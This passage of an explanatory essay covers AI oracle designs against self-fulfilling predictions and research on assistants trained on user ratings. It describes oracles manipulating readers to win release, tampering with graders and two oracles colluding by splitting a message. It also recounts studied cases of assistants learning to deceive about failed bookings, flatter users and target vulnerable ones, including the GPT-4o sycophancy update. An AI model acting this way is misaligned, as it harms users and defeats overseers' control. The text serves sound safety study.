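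Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and they describe two alternatives. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well the outcome suits the doctor. Someone must then write down everything the doctor cares about, which brings back the risk of a badly chosen objective, like the one that left the valley without an ambulance. The second estimates from the results how unpredictable each treatment's outcome was and subtracts that from the loss. It needs at least two results for every treatment the doctor uses, so it suits a clinic but not a decision that people make only once.

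Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete. Each one's loss is its own squared error minus its rival's. If the chosen treatment works with probability $g$, and the two forecasts for it are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first forecaster's expected loss is

$$(g - p_1)^2 - (g - p_2)^2.$$

The term for unpredictability cancels out because both forecasters face the same event, so neither gains by steering the doctor towards one that is easier to predict. Suppose the doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment, and one forecaster falsely claims 20% for the better treatment while the other, honest one says 50%. The doctor still chooses the better treatment, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.09 worse than its rival.

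Hudson proved that when the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium of this contest, and the forecasts for that option are honest. He also proved that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only contests of this kind can guarantee this result. The forecasters have a weaker incentive to be honest about options the decision-maker doesn't choose.

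He tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately trained the models in a way that rewarded influence, so the test shows whether the contest prevents manipulation, not how often manipulation arises by itself. Without the contest, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the contest, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. The contest also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Nobody has shown that it works as well when forecasters have different information about a complicated world.

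The contest doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast the founder should hear, because two forecasters tie whether they both announce 0.1 or both announce 0.9.

### Removing the influence or removing the choice

Researchers disagree about which part of the problem to remove. Some want the system to leave the influence of its own forecasts out of its predictions, so that it has no reason to look for forecasts that make themselves true. A counterfactual oracle, for instance, predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

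Heitzig objects that such a forecast describes the wrong world, because the person who asked will read it. In his example, the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle declines to answer, but only a 31% chance if the founder and her investors read "40%". He also thinks the influence is the point of asking, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He worries that an oracle with several self-consistent answers has to pick one, and that a capable system might learn to pick in favour of outcomes it prefers.

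An answer of 0.9 seems better for the founder, who wants to succeed. In an election, though, a forecast of either candidate's victory might make itself true, and voters disagree about which they want. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding predictions for the outcomes they bring about would essentially turn the predictor into an agent, giving goals to a system that was meant to have none.

### Answering with a set

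Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and that a fixed rule determine the set. A rule that only requires the set to contain the chance of success once people have read the report is too weak. It allows both the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. It also allows the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1, which gives no information.

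He therefore adds a requirement about how people use the answer. Someone who hears a range may narrow it down, for example by acting on only its most hopeful value. Whatever narrower reading people adopt, the resulting chance must still lie inside the original set. The set must also contain nothing else, so each value in it has to be the result of some reading. If $C$ is the set and $f(C')$ is the chance that results when people act on a narrower reading $C'$, the requirement is

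$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

One of the readings is empty and stands for getting no answer, so the 40% baseline is always in the set. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets the requirement. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is exactly one such smallest set, because enlarging a set never removes any of the readings it allows.

A program can build the answer from nothing:

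1. With no answer, the startup's chance is 0.40, so 0.40 goes in.
2. Announcing 0.40 gives 0.31, so 0.31 goes in too.
3. Announcing 0.31 alone gives 0.23, and announcing both numbers gives 0.27, so both results go in.
4. The program continues until nothing new appears, adding any values that the results approach without reaching.

If people don't react to the forecast at all, the process stops at the first number, and the oracle gives an ordinary forecast.

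For the startup, the smallest set is everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points up to 0.40. The set has gaps because Heitzig assumed that vague answers unsettle the founder and pull her chance back towards 0.40, which makes some numbers possible and others not. An investor would struggle to use such an answer, so Heitzig suggests allowing only unbroken intervals, the smallest of which here runs from 0.10 to 0.40. He proved that, under some extra conditions, the interval always runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated announcements starting from the baseline would reach.

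Neither answer includes 0.8 or 0.9, because announcements that start from 0.40 drift down to 0.1. Heitzig's even-handed version, which must include every self-consistent forecast, gives 0.10 to 0.90. That range treats the startup's possible futures alike but gives the founder very little information. The smallest set that meets the requirement covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no smaller set meets it.

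The set still influences the founder, as the results of different answers show:

| What the oracle reports | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 22% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 90% |

The smallest interval nearly halves the startup's chance compared with silence. Heitzig would accept this, since he set out to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence. But the oracle's designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and here that choice changes the founder's chance almost twofold. They can at least choose openly and before anyone asks a question, which is better than leaving the choice to the system.

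The proposal also depends on good estimates of how people would react to each possible answer. If the system estimated the baseline at 0.85 instead of 0.40, the smallest interval would run from 0.85 to 0.90, so a system that could bias this one estimate could influence the answer without choosing it directly. Heitzig would train the part that estimates reactions only for accuracy, and keep it separate from the procedure that builds the set. The Scientist AI programme, which aims to build a predictor with no goals of its own, has a similar separation. But people observe only the reaction to the answer they announce, so a mistake about the reaction to any other answer could go uncorrected indefinitely. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate those unobserved reactions.

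## Scoring answers as if nobody will read them, and limiting what can be said

A forecaster only slightly improves its score by scaring customers away from a bank. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) planned for a worse case, where an oracle gains far more by manipulating its readers than by answering them well. They assumed an arbitrarily intelligent system that always picks the output with the highest expected reward. Nobody knows how easily such a system could manipulate people, but Armstrong and O'Rourke reasoned that a design that works under the worst assumption should also work under milder ones.

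In their model, a person asks a question and the oracle makes a single decision, picking one output from the list $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e$. The first $n$ outputs are ordinary answers, after which the episode ends. The last one, $e$, is a text that gets its readers to release the oracle, perhaps through a bribe or a threat. Release brings the highest possible reward, so the oracle picks $e$. Larger rewards for good answers don't help, because by assumption none of them can match the reward for release.

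If the designers switched the oracle off before anyone read its output, it would gain nothing from being released. But it would also have no reason to answer correctly, because every output would earn the same reward.

### Paying only for unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design, the counterfactual oracle, restores the reason to answer correctly. After the oracle has answered, a random device determines whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people read it, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and been switched off. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, and a program stores it, waits for the event, and grades it.

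Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and $o$ the oracle's answer. Let $I_E$ equal 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error. Answers that people read contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = -P(E)\,\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(E[F \mid E] - o\big)^2\Big).$$

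A forecaster whose work people read can reduce the variance by making events more predictable. Here, the oracle is scored only when nobody has read $o$, so $o$ affects neither the variance nor the expected value of $F$. The oracle can improve only the last term, so its best answer is $o = E[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The output $e$ gets no reward if people read it and is a bad forecast if they don't.

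The oracle has to commit to an answer before the device determines whether people will read it. If the oracle could predict that people would read an answer, every answer it could give would earn zero, so an accurate one would have no advantage. The oracle must therefore be unable to predict or control the device.

The grader must be able to settle each question by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answers people read will be useful only if, after an answer is erased, somebody tests the treatment and gives the grader the result. A hospital would therefore have to run the trial on the occasions when it had received no advice.

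After an erasure, people must also not ask a second oracle the same question, however much they need an answer. If the first oracle can foresee that they will, its best answer becomes $E[F \mid E_1]$, the expected value when only its own answer goes unread. That value is affected by whatever people do after reading the second oracle's answer. They wanted $E[F \mid E_1, E_2]$, the expected value when nobody reads either answer.

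### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. A published forecast partly confirmed itself by influencing investors and customers. It turned a baseline profit $b$ into

$$0.7b + 0.6o.$$

For the company that would earn 6 if the network published nothing, the network learns to answer 6, because it receives feedback only on erased forecasts. Once people read that forecast, the company earns $4.2 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. The self-consistent forecast would be 10.5, since $4.2 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

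During training, the network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. By the formula, every profitable company would earn 30% more than its published forecast, even if the network were perfectly trained. The mean squared error on published forecasts would be about 19.

The experiment illustrates how much the design can reduce accuracy, but it does not test whether the design prevents manipulation. The network's only input was the name of a company, so it could not work out how investors would react, and none of its possible outputs could have talked anyone into anything. The published forecasts still raised the companies' profits by 30%, but training had not selected the forecasts for that effect.

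### An answer about a world in which nobody asked

Heitzig objects that counterfactual answers describe the wrong world, since whoever asks will read the answer. The gap between 6 and 7.8 is a small example of this problem. Heitzig raises the objection against several proposals, including the one in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Armstrong had already conceded in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, that a counterfactual answer might not mean anything real to its readers, since it concerns a world they don't live in.

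Readers can't always correct for this themselves. An investor who hears "6" and knows how the market reacts can work out that the company will earn 7.8. But if all the investors act on 7.8, the company will earn 8.88. If they allow for that too, it will earn 9.53. If they keep correcting, they will approach 10.5, the self-consistent forecast, even though the oracle never announced it.

How much the objection matters depends on the question. It doesn't apply to tomorrow's rainfall, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. For warnings, the counterfactual answer is the useful one. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose a dam will fail unless engineers repair it, and they will repair it if warned. A counterfactual oracle can warn them,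 but an oracle whose forecast had to stay correct after publication could not, because the repair would make the forecast wrong.

The engineers could also ask for two forecasts, one with the repair and one without, like the pair in Boeken and colleagues' Covid example. That isn't practical for Heitzig's startup, where too many people react to the answer in too many ways. For such questions, the choice is between a counterfactual answer and one that takes its readers into account. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that takes readers into account by treating each published prediction as an intervention in the world.

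### Where the incentive goes

A causal influence diagram helps show why the counterfactual oracle should not manipulate anyone. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects, a square for each decision the system makes and a diamond for its reward. The system has an incentive to influence something if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, ignoring any observations that make no difference to the best decision. It can influence something if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to that thing.

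*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) applied this test to oracles:

| Situation | Can the answer affect the world? | Does the state of the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, device erases the answer | No | Yes |

An ordinary oracle has both the incentive and the ability to influence events through its answers, so it could gain by predicting a bankruptcy that its own prediction would cause. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

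In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the design as two copies of the world. People read the answer in the first copy but not in the second, and only the second has an arrow to the reward. They also drew ordinary supervised learning, which they noted some writers call Tool AI. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples whose correct answers do not depend on what it says. It keeps answering as if its answers had no effect on the facts, even after people start to act on them. A predictor trained this way on old data, like the one in Karnofsky's outline, would therefore resemble a counterfactual oracle without any erasures.

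The method assumes that the causal influence diagram is correct and that the system is perfectly rational. A missing arrow can hide an incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* mentions that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. Few people drawing a diagram of that game would include an arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score.

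### Erasing answers only in the model

Really erasing answers wastes them, and people with an urgent question may be unwilling to risk losing one. Holtman's system therefore erases answers only in its planning model. It learns a model of the real world and makes an altered copy for planning, in which people always see a blank screen. It then searches for the text that best predicts what happens in that copy, and displays that text on the real screen. People can read every answer, and the search still takes no account of how they will react.

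The system has to predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, but its records contain no such cases because the real screen always displays an answer. Holtman describes random erasures as a form of exploration that supplies the missing cases. As an alternative, he suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question, if that answer was as uninformative about the current question as a blank screen. For example, a month in which the oracle forecast only rainfall might show how a bank does without a forecast about banks, but a month of forecasts about a rival bank would work less well.

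*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle might or might not learn to take its own influence into account, and old records don't settle which. Real erasures do, because an oracle that answered 10.5 for a company that then earned 6 would get a poor grade. This gives them another advantage over Holtman's version, which never runs that test.

### Too few graded answers

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, restated the design in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The oracle keeps learning while it is in use, training on questions chosen at random after it has answered them. These questions are a fair sample of the ones people ask, so the oracle can adjust as the world changes.

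A fair sample may still be small. If the device erases 1% of answers and the oracle needs 1,000 graded answers, people have to ask about 100,000 questions. If the forecasts are for a year ahead, the first grade also takes a year to arrive.

In the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant worried that the zero rewards would mislead a system that learns from its own record. Under squared error, for example, a perfect forecast scores zero, so a bad answer that people had read a hundred times and the grader had never seen would have a perfect record. Another participant replied that the system could skip learning whenever people read the answer, or do most of its learning on past data and use the erasures only to keep up to date. These changes deal with most of the problem for routine questions, but they do little for a question unlike any the grader has seen.

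Other people's oracles can also spoil the graded cases. Suppose two banks forecast the same share price, and each bank's device independently erases 1% of its forecasts. When the first bank's forecast goes unread, traders still read the second bank's forecast 99% of the time. Each oracle then learns from a market that the other has influenced, which erasure was supposed to prevent. A commenter under Dai's post noted that the owners would have to coordinate their erasures by using the same random numbers.

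### A grader that nobody watches

The design assumes that nothing the oracle writes can manipulate the grader. Dai at first thought this was easy to arrange. The oracle's answer would stay in protected storage until the event had happened, and a simple program would then measure the distance between the answer and the recorded result. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the grader is a physical machine, and a powerful system might find a way to change the number it computes, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

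Dai later revised his view, after the discussion had identified two kinds of system that training might produce. One minimizes the real distance between its forecast and the result, while the other minimizes the score the grader gives it. They behave identically as long as neither can tamper with anything, so the designers can't use scores to determine which one they have. The first kind isn't entirely safe either, since it could reduce the real distance by changing the result.

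Dai also asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than with a human grader. It surely is for an oracle that can only write a number into storage, because the grader is a program that subtracts one number from another and has no beliefs or fears to exploit. But the people in charge would have trouble noticing if something did go wrong, since the design forbids them to look at the answers being graded.

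The calculation also assumes that the oracle counts only the reward for the current question. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* pointed out that a nearly identical system will probably face a similar question after the designers switch off the current one. If the oracle's goals include helping its successors succeed, it could still benefit from writing a persuasive message to readers. Others replied that designers can define the reward to cover only one question. Doing so does not guarantee that training will produce a system with the same limited goal.

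### Predicting what people would have written

Restricting questions to numbers that a program can check would leave out most of what people want from an adviser. Armstrong held his contest to find ways around this. In his example, someone wants to know which of a million research projects to fund. They commit that, if the device erases the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. This makes the question gradable, but a forecast about a particular team can be tested only if that team is one of the two chosen, which would almost never happen with a million projects.

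One entry in *Contest* proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some future period if nobody saw its answer. If the answer was erased, people would write their posts as usual, and a program would measure how closely the predictions resembled them. Otherwise, researchers could read work that would have taken them months to produce. Another entry asked for the most useful message that people would want to send back to themselves after a week without the oracle's answer.

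A commenter asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. If a hostile AI takes over during the week when the oracle's answer goes unread, and writes the message the oracle is forecasting, then the most accurate forecast is the hostile AI's message. The grader would correctly give the oracle full marks for reproducing a manipulative text, even though the oracle had no incentive to manipulate anyone.

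The commenter who developed this worry concluded that people should not use oracles that can give long answers. Others thought that was too sweeping, because the hostile AI would have to spend effort on influencing a world other than its own and might not bother. Messages could also pass back through a chain of oracles from much further in the future. To break such chains, people could stop using oracles for a week whenever the device erased a one-week forecast. Someone suggested that insurance could compensate clients for the lost service. These precautions aren't needed for a forecast of a company's profit, because a single number leaves almost no room for a message.

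### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the oracle can say so that it has little room to manipulate anyone. The designers draw up a list $L$ of answers they are confident are harmless, and the oracle can choose only from the list. In the strictest version it can say only yes or no, and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it. For more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, but they would have to do this without knowing how persuasive a superhuman system could be.

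People read every answer and reward the oracle according to what happens next, so Heitzig's objection doesn't apply. They can grade the oracle using their own judgement, without defining success in advance. To choose a research project, for example, they could fund both the oracle's suggestion and one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion did.

But because people read the answers, self-fulfilling ones become possible again. Suppose an investor asks which of three companies' shares will rise most this week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

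$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the final rank of the one that the oracle names. First place earns 1 and last place earns 0. Without any advice, shares in companies A, B and C would rise by 5%, 4% and 1%. The table shows what happens if a recommendation adds half a percentage point to a company's rise, and what happens if it adds six points.

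| Company named | Rise if advice adds 0.5 points | Reward | Rise if advice adds 6 points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% (first) | 1 | 11% (first) | 1 |
| B | 4.5% (second) | 0.5 | 10% (first) | 1 |
| C | 1.5% (third) | 0 | 7% (first) | 1 |

With the weaker reaction, the oracle has to name A, which would have come first anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a question "top answer preserving". If $\varnothing$ stands for a blank answer, the condition is

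$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} E[R(o') \mid o = \varnothing] = \arg\max_{o' \in L} E[R(o')],$$

so the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. With the stronger reaction, any answer earns full marks, and the oracle decides which company wins. A short list does nothing to prevent this, and even a yes-or-no oracle could start a bank run.

Designers must also reward the oracle for each answer separately. If its reward depended on its total score over many questions, it could spread a harmful message across several answers that were harmless individually. Two oracles could also split a message between them. Suppose the designers trust any answer of up to five bits, which allows 32 possibilities, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each would choose from 32 safe halves, but nobody would have checked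 the $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ whole messages. If people can grade only the complete answer, both oracles gain by choosing halves that together form a message that gets them released.

This isn't a problem if people can check and reward the first half of an answer before they ask for the second. For example, a water company could ask which of 32 districts has a leak, confirm the answer with a pressure test, and only then ask which of 32 pipes to dig up. This wouldn't work for a ten-bit password, because people can't check half a password by trying it.

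An answer that is harmless to read may still be harmful to follow. In *Contest*, a commenter imagined an oracle choosing among several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI from arising. If that AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle would recommend a different action. The designers therefore have to check each option's consequences as well as its persuasiveness. Using people as graders also carries a risk, because an oracle rewarded according to funders' opinion of a project could name the team that is best at impressing funders.

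## What an adviser learns when it is trained on people's reactions

People reward a low-bandwidth oracle according to what happened after they followed its advice. Companies that run AI assistants collect judgements much faster, by asking users to rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. If a company then trains its assistant to give more of the answers that earned a thumbs up, those reactions become the assistant's objective, even though it still only gives answers.

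Suppose people ask an assistant about their quarrels. It takes the user's side regardless of the facts in 10% of its answers and is candid in the rest. Users approve of 60% of the answers that take their side and 50% of the candid ones. The company trains the assistant to imitate the approved answers, collects new ratings, and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of an answer that takes the user's side by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. The odds start at 1 to 9 and are about even after 12 rounds. After 25 rounds, the assistant takes the user's side 91% of the time.

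Nobody in this example planned to flatter anyone. Karnofsky trusted his tool because it didn't compare possible displays by their effect on the reader, but training on people's reactions does compare answers that way. Feedback gaming means winning good ratings in ways that don't serve the user. Sycophancy, a mild and common form, means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily.

### Training on simulated users

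Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used it in four kinds of conversation. Another language model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10, except in conversations about risky actions, where the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

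In each round, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations. They marked the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the assistant to respond more like the first group and less like the second. They repeated this with the updated assistant until the ratings stopped rising.

| Use | Sub-environments | Opening situations | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
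|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking help | 4 | 12,800 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To confirm false bookings, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 8 | 25,600 | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

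Before training, the assistant behaved well in almost all of these conversations, apart from some of its advice on risky actions and a fairly strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. For example, the original assistant told a user that a technical problem had interrupted a search for film festival tickets. The trained one claimed the search had worked and invented dates and a $50 price. Another trained assistant told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of a vital medicine probably wouldn't matter.

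Training produced such answers through random variation between replies, without a deliberate search for them. Slightly more indulgent replies got slightly better ratings, and this was enough to overcome the model's earlier safety training. The habits also spread to situations outside the training. For example, an assistant trained only to advise on risky actions also lied about bookings.

### Two users in a hundred

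In a real counselling service, many people would rate a hard truth higher than encouragement of a habit they want to break. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded approval of their harmful plans, and others, who rewarded good advice. The assistant also received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

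Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to give them harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice. One example compared its replies to two nearly identical messages from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his cook and his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the assistant praised him for admitting the harm and offered to explore its causes. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it blamed his staff and family and told him his wife should be more submissive.

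The shorter version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that vulnerable users received almost the same amount of harmful advice whatever their share of the population. It suggests that the number of examples matters more than the proportion, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If so, a model trained on feedback from a service with more users has more opportunity to learn to identify a small vulnerable group.

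The assistant could learn to tell which users were gameable without explicit notes about their gullibility. In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the researchers changed the clues that distinguished them. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to use the colours. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to tell them apart by what they wrote next and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

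This kind of targeting is hard to detect. Williams and colleagues gave the trained assistants two standard tests of flattery and one of toxic language, and published the scores in the 2025 conference version of the paper. Lower scores are better.

| Assistant | Flattery in quiz answers | Flattery about users' work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
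| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The assistant that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests, because the tests contained nothing that resembled those users. Reading conversations at random would work better, but a sample of 100 would still have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

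### Safety data and AI judges

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. This helped only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. In therapy conversations, the added examples left the assistant harmful but made it score better than the original on all three tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

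They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

The judge caught most of the harmful replies in therapy conversations and to political questions. But among the borderline replies it let through, the more indulgent ones got higher ratings, and the assistant generalised from them to extreme behaviour it had never been trained on. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation. A developer could therefore prevent much of this harm by using the same judge to screen replies before users see them.

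The judge often missed the problem in booking help and advice on risky actions. The researchers had explicitly told it that hiding a booking error from the user was deceptive, and screening did stop the assistant from confirming false bookings. But the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead. It told the festival-goer that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compared such fixes to whack-a-mole because the ratings still reward manipulation after each form of it has been removed.

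Asking the trained assistant for its reasons also gave little protection. It had not been trained to write out its reasoning, but when researchers asked it to, it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The assistant still recommended it and wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". It occasionally described exploiting the user's weaknesses, but someone looking only for an explicit plan to manipulate would have missed most of the harm.

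### What simulated users can show

The researchers wrote the instructions that made gullible users reward bad advice, so their experiments show how such ratings affect training, but not how often real people give them. The researchers acknowledged that some of the situations were unrealistic. For example, the booking system always failed, and people who took a harmful risk always enjoyed it. GPT-4o-mini made most of the judgements about harm, but it had trouble recognising subtler harms.

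Williams and colleagues answered that only a small minority of users need to rate this way for the result to matter. That is a good reply if the assistant can tell who those users are. They found harmful behaviour in several other small models too. They also cited a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues, in which real people rated answers to factual and coding questions, and training led a model to mislead them about which answers were correct.

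### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the problem in a product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

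OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A simple example shows how a moderate change in weights can do this. Suppose expert raters score a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and users score the flattering one 0.1 points higher. If the experts' ratings have weight $w$ and the users' ratings have weight $1-w$, the candid answer's advantage is

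$$0.2w - 0.1(1-w) = 0.3w - 0.1.$$

Training makes candid answers more common when $w = 0.4$ and flattering answers more common when $w = 0.3$, even though users' tastes and the experts' opinions are the same in both cases.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the flattery because it measured approval, which the training had already been raising.

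The episode shows what can happen in practice better than a simulation does, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and the company had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

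According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them were vulnerable, that would have been ten million people. OpenAI reduced the flattery within days by changing the model's standing instructions and then restoring the earlier model. It added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when users' ratings looked good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had this problem and that fully solving it would require larger changes to how companies train models.

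### How flattery affects users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery from AI models changes what people think and intend to do. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. When users described plainly harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47% of them.

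Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. One version affirmed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other disapproved. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary dispute. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

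People still preferred the flattering advice. In the live conversations, they rated its quality 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Some described flattering models as "objective" or "honest". A company that chose between the two chatbots by their ratings would keep the one that left people less willing to apologise. Claude's users showed a similar preference in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

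People who were told that advice came from an AI system trusted it less than the same words attributed to a human, but it influenced them just as much. The influence didn't depend on a warm tone, so making an assistant sound more neutral probably wouldn't protect people either.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from disapproval making people more apologetic. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured intentions straight after the advice, not whether people later made peace. The 11 models were from GPT-4o's generation, and the percentages for the assistants of late 2026 may be quite different.

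### Recommender systems

Sites that recommend videos or articles also give advice, and they were learning from people's reactions, usually clicks, long before chatbots did. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a system whose makers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve by learning more about its users. It can also improve if its recommendations change the users, or change which users stay, so that clicks become easier to predict. They called this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift.

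Suppose half of a site's visitors follow celebrity scandals, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half have varied tastes, and it predicts their clicks correctly 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations drive away some visitors with varied tastes and turn others into scandal followers, until scandal followers make up 80% of the audience, overall accuracy rises to 84%, even though the system predicts neither group's clicks any better than before.

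Whether training rewards this depends on how the training is done. Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it weren't there, and they warn that a change in the training method can reveal it. For example, an engineer might adjust a system after each click, according to whether it predicted that click correctly. A recommendation then gets no credit for changing next month's audience. But if the engineer runs ten versions of the system for a month and keeps the most accurate, which may seem like ordinary quality control, a version that has made its audience more predictable has an advantage.

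### Who gives the ratings, and when

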